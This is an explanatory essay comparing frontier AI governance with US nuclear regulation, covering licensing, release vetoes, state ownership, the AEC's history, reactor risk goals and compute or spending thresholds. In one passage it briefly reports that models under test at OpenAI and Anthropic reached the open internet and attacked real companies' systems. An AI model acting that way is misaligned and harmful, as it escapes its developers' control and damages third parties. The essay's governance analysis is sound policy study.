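# Nuclear-Style Governance of Frontier AI: Standards, Monitoring, State Control over Release, and State Development

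## Who sets the rules, who runs the models and who decides on release

Proposals for nuclear-style governance of frontier AI would apply arrangements that governments already use for nuclear technology to the most capable AI models. In the mildest version, the state writes safety standards, checks that firms meet them and helps firms prevent theft, but the firms still own and run their models. In stronger versions, the state decides whether a firm may offer a model to outsiders, or builds the models itself. For several years, these ideas were mostly confined to papers, open letters and speeches. On 12 June 2026, the US government forced the developer Anthropic to cut off access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. No government had previously made a firm withdraw a frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*.

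### Models, weights and release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, such as the models behind Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT. As that level rises, last year's frontier model may become ordinary. Some writers also include danger in the definition. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 scholarly works, uses the term for highly capable models whose abilities could pose a severe risk to public safety. The choice of definition matters for legislation, because a rule for the most capable models can miss a dangerous one that is slightly less capable. Regulating dangerous models instead requires someone to measure danger first.

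A developer trains such a model by running a long computation on many thousands of specialised chips, during which software adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights are stored as files, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model without the training data, the staff or most of the money that went into it. Unlike nuclear capability, weights can spread around the world within hours, as *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out.

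Between training and the public lies a stage that outsiders rarely see. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model for real work before release, or without any release at all. There is a lot of it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now write most of the code at the major AI companies. Keeping a model inside the firm does not make it harmless, either. In July 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that models under test had reached the open internet and attacked the systems of real companies, incidents that the former US ambassador to NATO Ivo Daalder recounts in *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*

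Release means making a model available outside the firm that built it, and it comes in degrees. A firm can limit access to a short list of partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, only selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software got it at first. A firm can also sell access to everybody through an app while keeping the weights on servers it controls, or it can publish the weights. A state order to withdraw a model can work while the weights are only on the firm's servers, but not after they are published, because the firm cannot recall the copies.

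### Six functions, four arrangements

Talk of "nationalising" AI conflates several questions. The Cairo Review distinguishes custody of the models, authority over release, control of access and ultimate decision rights, and treats the formal seizure of a company as only the extreme end of a continuum. Dividing these slightly further gives six jobs that somebody has to do under any arrangement.

Governing and running a frontier model involves six roles. The first is setting standards for how much risk is acceptable, which tests a model must go through and what safeguards each level of danger requires. The second is checking compliance by running tests, reading records or placing staff inside the firm. The third is protecting the weights against theft, and the fourth is deciding on release. The last two are operating the model, which means running it on computers, serving its users and watching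 for misuse, and owning it.

Running a model can involve companies other than its developer, because developers depend on cloud companies for much of their computing. According to public reporting cited by The Cairo Review, Amazon's cloud arm, rather than a government inspector, alerted US officials in June 2026 to a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. Checking a model is also easy to confuse with deciding whether to release it, but an examiner may have no power to stop a model it finds dangerous.

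Who does each job depends on the arrangement:

| Function | Self-regulation | Standards-and-monitoring model | Private operation under final state control | State development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Firms, alone or through an industry body | State | State | State |
| Checking compliance | Firms and reviewers they choose | State, or examiners it approves | State, or examiners it approves | State, checking its own project |
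| Protecting against theft | Firms | Firms, with state help | Firms, with state help | State |
| Deciding on release | Firm | Firm | State (an agency or a court) | State |
| Operating | Firm | Firm | Firm | State or its contractors |
| Owning | Firm | Firm | Firm | State, or contractors on its terms |

Under self-regulation, firms set the rules, run the models and decide on release, though they may police one another. AI executives who met at the White House on 29 September 2026 promised internal controls and outside analysts in place of government rules, The Straits Times reports in *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*. A firm can also decide against release. OpenAI did so with its latest model, citing safety concerns, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the San Diego broadcaster KPBS relayed in *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI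 safety?* But the decision may rest with one person, which worries the nuclear scholar Rebecca Gibbons (2026). In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, she compares the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic with the US president, who alone can order a nuclear launch.

OpenAI has drawn up the clearest example of the standards-and-monitoring model, a 2026 blueprint for a federal law that would make evaluation mandatory for the most capable models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models, would evaluate them. CAISI could recommend fixes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. A journalist Mowshowitz also quotes points out that the blueprint is unclear about what should happen if the evaluation suggests that a model is too dangerous to deploy.

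Amodei would fill that gap by letting the government block or reverse the release of a model that presents unacceptable risks. He wants outside testing of every model above a set amount of training computation, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the model, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. Anthropic would still own and run Claude. How much control the government would have depends heavily on how the law is drafted. Under the bill that Anthropic later shared with members of Congress, only the Department of Commerce could act against a model, and only by asking a federal judge to halt it, as the law firm Baker Botts explains in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

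State development is the furthest from present practice, and even under it, ownership can be unclear. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a single project under direct government control to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas. The project would not require literal nationalisation, the transfer of firms or their key assets to the state, though the result might be much the same. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a gentler approach, in which a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies would get priority access to the best chips. Private developers would not be forbidden to train rival models, but they would lack the chips to do so and would join the partnership instead.

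The standards-and-monitoring model and private operation under final state control differ in one row of the table, the decision on release. According to The Cairo Review, the main fight after the Fable 5 affair is over who has the authority to release models, much more than over who owns the laboratories.

### Two opposite precedents

"Nuclear" can point to either side of the table, because the nuclear field contains two regimes that have little in common.

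For nuclear weapons, the state fills every role. Title 42 of the US Code, as published on the government site GovInfo, makes it unlawful for any person, inside or outside the United States, to knowingly take part in developing, making, acquiring or possessing an atomic weapon. The only exception is the government's own weapons work under section 2121.

Reactors are under a different rule. Section 2131, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *United States Code, 2015 Edition* (2015), forbids any person to manufacture, possess or use a "utilization or production facility", which includes power reactors, except under a licence from the Commission. (GovInfo has a more recent text with the same wording.) The Commission was originally the Atomic Energy Commission; its successor in this work is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC. So a company may own a reactor, run it and sell the electricity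 if it has the licence and keeps to its terms. Congress began allowing this in 1954, after eight years of state monopoly.

Somebody who wants AI governed "like nuclear" may therefore mean that private firms should run it under supervision, or that private firms should not have it at all. Daalder shows how easy it is to move from the first meaning to the second. He cites both the ban on private weapons and the licensing and inspection of civilian nuclear work, then concludes that the state should control and own AI, and even suggests that the European Union buy Anthropic. Only the weapons ban supports that conclusion. In civilian nuclear work, private companies handle a dangerous technology under licence, which is roughly what his opponents want for AI.

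People tend to choose the precedent that fits what they want done. Heads of AI laboratories have mostly cited civilian nuclear regulation, to call for an oversight body. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* reports that both he and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes around the world. Amodei uses the nuclear comparison more sparingly, preferring to compare today's models with aircraft and reserving "weaponizable nuclear materials" for systems that may come later and need harsher rules. David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's safety framework before he left, looks to nuclear plants as an engineering example because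 their layers of redundant safeguards keep one human error from ending in disaster.

US officials tend to compare AI to the atomic bomb, but they draw opposite lessons from the comparison. On 30 June 2026 the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, likened the capabilities of frontier models to "digital nuclear weapons", which The Straits Times interpreted as a tacit defence of the administration's hard line on releases. Others use the comparison to argue for developing AI faster. Gibbons cites the energy secretary, Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", and a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop advanced AI first.

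Scholars also use the comparison for other purposes. Hatz sorts the 43 works into four groups: the early years of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The last group is relatively new, and it includes the use of the NRC as a possible blueprint. Two nuclear policy specialists, LaRoche and Panda (2026), argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI domestically is harder and more urgent than building international schemes, and should come first. Some people want to drop the comparison, including Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips in question, and who says he recommends his products to his family but does not recommend atomic bombs to anyone.

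### The licence inside the "light-touch" model

The standards-and-monitoring model can arguably be called "light-touch", because the state owns and operates nothing and the firm decides when to release its product. Supporters can add that nuclear power has worked in much this way for decades, with private companies running the plants.

Reactor regulation is among the strictest in any industry, and the state decides whether a reactor may begin operating by granting or refusing a licence. A faithful copy for AI would therefore belong in the third column, private operation under final state control. The standards-and-monitoring model leaves out the licence. OpenAI has proposed both versions. Altman suggested an NRC for AI, and the NRC's central power is to refuse a licence, whereas the company's 2026 blueprint proposes an evaluator with no power to refuse anything.

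Even the case for self-regulation depends partly on government licensing. In the Los Angeles Times piece *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), David Victor, a professor of public policy at UC San Diego, offers the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations as a model. Nuclear companies set up the institute after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island so that their experts could inspect one another's plants, and Victor credits it with making the industry safer and more profitable. He also concedes that firms police themselves partly because they fear what government might otherwise do, and that this threat is no longer credible in AI. The nuclear companies faced more than a threat, since each already needed a federal licence to run its plant.

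Several American proposals fall near the boundary between monitoring and state control over release. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would treat AI the way the country treats nuclear materials, with a government scale of hazard levels and federal examiners stationed inside the firms. This oversight is intrusive but includes no explicit veto over release. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 2026 calls for independent audits to verify that developers meet federal safeguards before they release a model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. This amounts to monitoring if a firm that fails the audit may still release its model, and to licensing if it may not.

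Testing can also become a permit system without a change in the law. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects this to happen gradually if the testing is classified, so he wants a civilian agency to do it mostly in the open. Critics of the June 2026 orders against Anthropic thought this had already happened.

Even a state veto over release would be looser than the reactor rule in its timing. A company needs a licence before it may even possess a reactor. The closest AI equivalent to switching on a reactor is internal deployment, when a developer first puts a trained model to work. A veto that applies only at release comes later, when the model may already have spent months writing its developer's code.

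## From state monopoly to licensed private reactors

Reactor licensing is a remnant of a much larger state monopoly. For eight years after the Second World War, the US government owned the country's atomic bombs, the material inside them and the plants that made that material, and it controlled most of the related knowledge. Over the next two decades, Congress transferred parts of this monopoly to private firms, but the government kept the weapons and the power to refuse a licence.

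### What the state held in 1946

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian body of five members, and ordered the president to transfer to it the wartime bomb project's assets, including weapons and their parts, factories, patents, drawings and contracts. The AEC became the owner of all "fissionable material" in the country, meaning plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else that can release substantial energy in a chain reaction. Private owners lost title to such material but received compensation, and the AEC could let them keep possession of it. The AEC also owned every plant that produced the material, except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time.

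The AEC could still hire private contractors to run its factories, under frequent inspection and its own security rules, and it could give small amounts of material to researchers and doctors. Congress was more lenient about raw uranium, which people could own, though they needed a licence to transfer or export it once it was mined.

The Act let the AEC license civilian uses, but only after it had reported to the president on the likely social, economic and international effects and the report had lain before Congress for 90 days. No licence could cover an activity that produced fissionable material, even as a by-product. This ruled out private power stations, because an ordinary uranium-fuelled reactor makes plutonium as it runs. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, the NRC's official history, call the result a "virtual Government monopoly".

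Atomic information was secret by default. The Act defined Restricted Data as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Such data stayed restricted until the AEC decided that publishing it would do no harm. Most government secrecy requires an official to classify a particular document, but this data was restricted because of its subject alone, with no exception for ideas that a scientist had worked out privately. Passing on Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty if a jury recommended it. Congress also abolished patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for producing fissionable material, compensated the holders, and required inventors to report new inventions of this kind to the AEC.

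Because the definition covered power generation, it kept electricity companies from learning much about reactors. The companies complained about this more than about fuel ownership, at least in the hearings that Walker and Wellock describe.

### Private reactors on borrowed fuel

Congress allowed licensed private reactors in 1954 because officials feared that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would build a civilian nuclear industry first. Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race". President Eisenhower, alarmed by the first Soviet hydrogen device, also wanted to show the world that the atom had peaceful uses. A shortage of electricity had little to do with the decision, since forecasts at the time gave nuclear power an important role eventually but showed no immediate need for it.

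Walker and Wellock observe that the same Cold War calculations had earlier produced the monopoly. Rivalry with the Soviet Union was thus a reason to exclude private firms and, eight years later, a reason to admit them. An argument that the United States must beat China in AI is similarly compatible with almost any arrangement of owners and operators, so choosing one requires a further premise.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* allowed a company to own and run a reactor if the AEC licensed it. A commercial licence lasted up to forty years and could be renewed. The company had to follow the AEC's safety rules and give the AEC any technical information it needed for safety or defence, and it could not be under foreign control. The AEC first granted a construction permit based on a safety analysis, then, once the plant was finished, decided whether the company could load fuel and start the reactor.

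Companies could own reactors, but the government still owned the fuel. The law now called this fuel special nuclear material, meaning plutonium and certain enriched forms of uranium. The AEC supplied it to the companies it licensed and charged them for its use. The government also owned any plutonium that private reactors produced, and paid the companies a "fair price" for making it. If Congress declared war or a national emergency, the AEC could suspend licences, take back the fuel, and enter plants and order their operation, with compensation for damage.

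Restricted Data still covered the same three subjects, but Congress instructed the AEC to keep reviewing what it could safely release. Companies could now gain access to the technical knowledge if their staff passed background investigations.

Companies were slow to invest because nuclear plants were certain to cost much more than coal plants, and nobody knew which reactor design would work best. In January 1955 the AEC offered to do research for companies in its own laboratories, pay for some of their research, and waive fuel charges for seven years. The companies would provide the capital for the plants. By August, five companies or groups of companies had announced plans, two of them without asking for government help. This pleasantly surprised the AEC but did not satisfy Democrats on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the agency for Congress. In 1956 two of them introduced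 a bill that would have made the AEC build six pilot plants itself. The bill failed narrowly. State development of civilian reactors remained a serious alternative, and to avoid it the AEC had to show that private firms were making progress.

### The state sells the fuel

Congress removed another part of the state monopoly in August 1964, when it passed the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act (text on GovInfo). The Act repealed the rule that all such material belonged to the United States and let companies own it under licence. The AEC could keep leasing fuel to power reactors until the end of 1970. After that it could only sell the fuel, and the remaining leases had to end by mid-1973. From 1969 companies could also pay to have their own uranium enriched at the AEC's plants, which the AEC kept.

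In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, President Johnson (1964) described compulsory state ownership as no longer appropriate for a growing civilian industry. In his *Statement by the President on the First Privately Owned Facility*, about a plant for recovering usable material from spent fuel, he also praised the policy of turning over to industry the services it had shown it could perform.

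The 1964 law also changed the justification for regulation, and this change bears more directly on AI. In 1954 Congress had justified regulation partly because companies were using government property. It now deleted that finding and restated the aim as government control of nuclear material "whether owned by the Government or others". Safety and national defence were sufficient grounds without government ownership. Companies still needed licences after the fuel was sold, and the AEC kept its emergency power to take fuel back. On this precedent, a government could license frontier models without first owning any part of them.

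### Who holds the weapons

The 1954 Act opened reactors to private companies while keeping the ban on private possession of atomic weapons. Contractors have run weapons laboratories for the government, but the government has always owned the weapons.

In 1946 Congress gave the stockpile to the civilian AEC rather than to the army. The AEC could make weapons only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year, and the president could direct it to deliver weapons to the armed forces. A committee of military officers advised the AEC, and military objections to the AEC's actions could go up to the president.

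Starting under Eisenhower, the military obtained custody of nearly every weapon in the stockpile, according to President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. It still needed the president's authority to use them, given directly or delegated in advance. The 1954 Act had left the provisions on making and holding weapons largely unchanged, so the transfer from civilian to military custody did not require a new agreement in Congress.

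Even for bombs, state control was therefore divided within the government. One agency built them, another came to hold them, and the president alone decided on their use. Anyone proposing state control of frontier models has to specify whether a civilian agency, the military or the president's office would hold the weights, and whether the holder could also decide how to use them.

### Promoter and regulator in one agency

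The 1954 Act required the AEC to keep building weapons, encourage a private nuclear industry, and protect the public from that industry's hazards. In a longer history on the NRC website, Walker calls this the AEC's "statutory conflict of interest".

The commissioners cared about safety and knew that a bad accident could end the industry. But the safety of a new technology was largely a matter of judgement, whereas Congress could plainly see a failure to build reactors. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the great hazard was unnecessary regulation, which might kill nuclear power before it was born.

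In 1956, for example, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a more complex and less familiar type of reactor, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts reported that there was too little information to be confident the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he had been invited to the groundbreaking and planned to attend. The AEC refused to give the experts' report to the governor of Michigan, and offered it to the Joint Committee only if the committee kept it secret. It then granted the permit by three votes to one. One commissioner in the majority admitted that they would not ordinarily do this, but said that waiting might delay a very important programme.

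The AEC's permit was conditional on the company settling the safety questions before it ran the reactor, but Congress was angry enough to change the procedure. In 1957 it made the experts' reports public and required a public hearing on every reactor application, attaching both rules to a liability-insurance law that the AEC badly wanted. The Joint Committee's staff had also considered splitting the agency in two. They advised against it for the time being, mainly because a body that only regulated would struggle to recruit qualified people.

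The strain grew with the industry. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff increased by about half, while its licensing and inspection work increased roughly sevenfold. The new reactors were also much larger, and experts realised that a melted core might break through the containment building. Public safety now depended heavily on the emergency cooling system, which floods the core with water when the normal supply fails. Yet the AEC moved money from safety research on existing designs to developing the fast breeder reactor.

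In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core nine inches long. About 90 per cent of the emergency water ran out through the simulated break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many respects, so the tests did not show that the cooling systems would fail. But the result surprised the researchers and cast doubt on the methods for predicting what would happen in such an accident. The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from the Joint Committee for a while, and rushed out interim rules in the hope of avoiding a public debate. The hearings that followed lasted 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

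Walker and Wellock think the AEC's regulators were more conscientious than their reputation suggests. They had often imposed costly requirements over the industry's protests. But the agency also wanted reactors built, so critics compared it to a fox guarding a henhouse, and it had trouble persuading people that it had looked hard for reasons to refuse them.

Distrust was only one reason for the AEC's breakup. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that would focus on licensing plants and presumably do it faster. The U.S. Congress report on the resulting bill gave its purposes as consolidating federal energy research and upgrading the regulation of nuclear power. So both people who wanted stricter oversight and people who wanted quicker permits supported the split. President Ford signed the bill on 11 October 1974, as Wellock and Boyle (2025) recount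 in *Atomic Fission*. On 19 January 1975 the NRC took over regulation, and a new Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and development. The research agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

The NRC (2014) credits the separation with "ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry". The NRC is not a neutral judge of its own creation, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island badly damaged its credibility. The separation was still a real change, because the AEC's regulatory staff had worked under commissioners who could put development first, while the NRC had final authority over safety and no reactor programme of its own to protect.

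The US government now has a similar mix of aims in AI. The Department of Commerce houses CAISI and would go to court against dangerous models under Anthropic's bill, but it also has the job of promoting American business. An official there who delays a model is much more likely to hear complaints about losing ground to China than to get credit for preventing an accident.

### Letting go and taking over

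The transfers, set side by side, look like this:

| | From 1946 | From 1954 | From 1964 | From 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possessing weapons | State | State | State | State |
| Owning reactor fuel | AEC | AEC, which leased it to firms | Firms allowed, under licence | Firms allowed, under licence |
| Owning and running power reactors | State only | Firms allowed, under licence | Firms allowed, under licence | Firms allowed, under licence |
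| Deciding whether a private reactor may run | No private reactors | AEC | AEC | NRC |
| Promoting nuclear power | AEC | AEC | AEC | Energy Research and Development Administration, then Department of Energy |

At each step the state gave up something it already controlled, which put it in a strong position to set terms. A utility in 1955 needed the AEC's fuel, data and permission. Private reactors had been illegal until the state began licensing them, so a utility that was refused a licence lost only a project it could not have pursued before.

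Unlike nuclear power, frontier AI began in private firms, which trained the models, own the weights and employ most of the people who understand them. Private companies also supply the chips, so the government has no equivalent of leased fuel to withhold. When it imposes a licence on a developer, it restricts a business that already has customers, as it did in June 2026 with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Secrecy would also be harder to establish. The 1946 Act protected knowledge that came mostly from a secret government project, whereas a Restricted Data rule for AI would have to cover methods that several competing firms already use and researchers have partly published.

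A full return to the 1946 arrangement would also be expensive. Even then, when there was little fissionable material to buy, Congress promised its private owners just compensation.

States could still gain control over the release of frontier AI. Governments often start licensing activities that previously required no license, and the 1964 law separated control from ownership. But the nuclear case offers little precedent for a state gaining control over an industry that developed without it, because the state controlled nuclear power from the start and relaxed that control as the industry matured.

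### Success story or warning

Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, regard the 1954 Act as a model for AI. In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), they argue that the Act let private firms commercialise nuclear technology under a single federal regulator, and helped the United States lead in both civilian and military uses while keeping them safe. They conclude that a country facing a great-power rival needs clear, centralised rules that encourage business.

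An opinion piece summarised on OODA Loop draws nearly the opposite lesson. It responds to people who want the government to own AI infrastructure and private firms to operate it, as under the AEC. It argues that the AEC prioritised bombs over electricity, which could otherwise have become almost free in time, and it favours open experimentation with light regulation.

The case for success is the better supported one, but it oversimplifies. Private reactors followed the 1954 Act. Six sizeable ones were running by 1962, and in 1967 utilities ordered 31 more, almost half of all the generating capacity they bought that year. But federal help sustained the industry in its first years, and the boom owed much to General Electric and Westinghouse, which sold complete plants at fixed prices and lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them. Military leadership came from the part of the system that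 Congress never opened to private ownership. Congress also broke up the AEC, the single regulator that de La Bruyère and Picarsic admire, twenty years after the Act. Central rules may well be a good idea for AI, but the AEC is poor evidence for having one agency both regulate and promote the industry.

The warning is right that secrecy and state ownership kept companies out for the first eight years and that weapons came first, but it is wrong about what the companies would have done otherwise. The promise of nearly free electricity goes back to Strauss, who in 1954 predicted power "too cheap to meter". Walker and Wellock call this a flight of fancy that neither the AEC nor the industry shared. Once private reactors were legal, the AEC spent years coaxing hesitant utilities to build them. General Electric asked for more government involvement and got it. It told Congress in 1957 that without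 government-backed insurance it would stop work on a plant already under construction near Chicago.

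## Setting standards: risk limits for reactors and thresholds for models

The NRC's power to refuse a licence is only as useful as its criteria for refusing one. No reactor is perfectly safe, so the agency has to turn "safe enough" into requirements that engineers can meet and inspectors can check. It does this partly with design rules and partly with estimates of how often a plant that follows those rules will still have an accident. AI developers and governments have begun to write rules for frontier models, but they have almost no comparable estimates.

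### From barriers to numbers

The design rules came first, and they rest on defence in depth, the principle that a plant should have several barriers so that one can hold if another fails. In an ordinary American reactor, metal tubes seal in the fuel, a steel vessel and its pipes hold the fuel and the cooling water, and a containment building encloses all of it. Engineers also choose a set of "design-basis accidents", such as a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe, that the plant must withstand without harm to people outside. It must do so even if one component of its safety systems fails at the same moment. Some rules are very specific, such as the limit of 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) on the temperature of the fuel tubes during such an accident, which came out of the 135 days of hearings on emergency cooling.

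A plant can satisfy every rule of this kind and still be vulnerable to a series of small failures that the rules don't cover. Probabilistic risk assessment is a method for finding such series and estimating how likely they are. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) traces the method to the engineer Chauncey Starr, who set out a framework for weighing technological risks in 1969, and to the *Reactor Safety Study*, which the new NRC published in 1975. The study estimated probabilities at three levels: damage to the core, escape of radiation from the containment, and illness or death among people exposed.

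Much of the method consists of multiplying probabilities. Suppose, to use made-up figures, that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation and that each of two emergency pumps fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the pumps fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 attempts, and the core loses its cooling once in 10 million years. But a flood in the pump room or a mechanic who reassembles both pumps wrongly could disable both. If such a shared cause disables them once in 1,000 attempts, the accident becomes about eleven times as likely. An assessment that misses shared causes can therefore be badly wrong even if every individual figure in it is right.

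The 1975 study had weak data on some equipment and overlooked causes such as earthquakes and ageing parts, and the NRC backed away from it in January 1979. Two months later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with minor faults and a stuck valve, which the operators misread. The accident resembled the small failures in the study much more than the large pipe break in the design rules, and the study's method came back into favour.

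In 1986 the NRC finally stated how much risk it would accept. A reactor should add no more than 0.1 per cent to either its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident or their risk of dying of cancer. Those effects are hard to calculate for a particular plant, because they depend on the weather and on how fast people leave, so the NRC uses two simpler figures instead. Core damage should occur no more than about once in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A large early release, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can get away, should occur no more than about once in 100,000 reactor-years. Both figures are goals, which the NRC consults when, for example, a company wants to alter a plant. A reactor does not lose its licence because its estimated rate of core damage is once in 9,000 reactor-years, and the legally binding requirements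 are still mostly design rules.

The United States has about 95 reactors. If every one were exactly at the goal of one in 10,000 per year, the country would damage a core about once a century, and the chance of at least one such accident in 40 years would be nearly one in three. The chance of a large early release somewhere in the country would be about 1 in 1,000 each year. Many operators estimate their plants' risk to be well below the goal, so these figures are closer to a ceiling than a forecast. Whether one damaged core per century is acceptable is a separate question from how likely it is. Starr already drew this distinction, as Guerra and Khlaaf note: science can help estimate the likelihood, while acceptance depends on what the public values.

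In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations by November 2026 and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. He also told it to reconsider the assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, adds some risk of cancer, and the requirement to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable even when they are already under the legal limit. The order did not name the core-damage and large-release goals among its targets. Guerra and Khlaaf object that nobody has a tested replacement for the two radiation principles, and that the White House has reduced the NRC's independence at the same time. They attribute much of the hurry to AI companies, which want nuclear electricity for their data centres and might themselves get a regulator modelled on the NRC.

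### Which models, or which firms

Power reactors are easy to recognise, but a law on frontier AI has to begin by defining what it covers. Most "thresholds" in AI policy do only this. They are closer to the legal definition of special nuclear material than to the NRC's risk goals, because crossing one brings a model under the rules without showing whether it is dangerous.

The most familiar threshold for models is the compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. An amendment added the condition that the computing cost over $100 million. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 operations for its strictest class of general-purpose models. Lawmakers like compute because a developer can count it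 and predict it before training starts. They also assumed that more pretraining was the way to more capable models, as Caputo (2025) observes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. Pretraining is the first and traditionally by far the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

That assumption began to fail within weeks of the veto, according to Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). OpenAI's next frontier model, o1, improved through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and through extra computing time spent on each answer. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding even though it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that nobody has settled which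 computing should count towards a threshold. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed run from a saved copy, and each choice about what to include gives firms room to stay just under the threshold.

Figures from 2026 make the problem look worse. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, often far fewer, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. He said that some of these models advanced the frontier. A law with SB 1047's threshold would have missed these models.

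A capability threshold applies once a model can do something dangerous, such as give substantial help with a biological weapon, so it does not rely on a stand-in for danger. These abilities are what people worry about, but a developer can test for them only after building much of the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a firm under the law, the firm has a reason not to look. The US government classifies the test that decides which models its 2026 arrangements cover. This secrecy makes the test harder to prepare for, but also harder for outsiders to criticise.

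Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather apply the rules to developers than to individual models. Their sample text covers any firm that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They compare this with banking, where a bank's later actions can make a safe product risky, and contrast it with medicines, which change little once they leave the factory. A developer-based rule can cover dangers that do not come from any single model, such as a stolen algorithm, an employee who sabotages internal systems, or a hundred small models working together. It also removes the need to decide when an updated model counts as new. The firm would report regularly on whatever it is training, storing or using, including internal deployments.

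Courts and bank regulators already know how to deal with firms that split their spending among subsidiaries to stay under a threshold. A more serious objection, which Ball and Ramakrishnan raise themselves, is that dangerous abilities may become cheap enough for a firm spending $50 million to build what only the largest developers can build now. They have no good answer for that case. For the next few years, though, a spending threshold seems the best of the three ways to decide whom a law covers. The harder problem, which it doesn't solve, is deciding how safe the next model from a covered developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI has to be.

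### A risk budget for models

Some researchers want to adopt the nuclear answer to that as well. Hatz describes proposals for "affirmative safety", under which a developer would have to show that its activities keep certain risks below limits set in advance, instead of waiting for a regulator to find a fault. It would do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets those limits. The developer of a frontier model might argue that the model can't help with a weapon because it fails at essential steps. If the model can help, the developer could argue that filters and monitoring would stop anyone who tried, or that the model would reliably refuse. Each argument needs different evidence, and the argument from inability gets weaker with every generation of models.

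A developer can write a safety case without taking it seriously. Guerra and Khlaaf oppose letting language models draft reactor licensing documents because, they say, the purpose of licensing is to reason about why a plant is safe and to explore alternative designs. A developer that had its own model write the safety case would be open to the same objection. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another "for real", and he doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined firm could not game.

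A numerical limit would make a safety case harder to fudge, but it would also require an enormous amount of evidence. No government has adopted such a limit, but suppose a country tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a frontier model causes a catastrophe, and developers release 20 frontier models a year. If the risk is divided equally among the releases, each may carry a risk of 1 in 200,000. The industry-wide limit would be about a hundred times stricter than the core-damage goal applied to the whole American reactor fleet. That seems fair, since the radioactive material from a damaged core can stay inside the containment, as most of it did at Three Mile Island.

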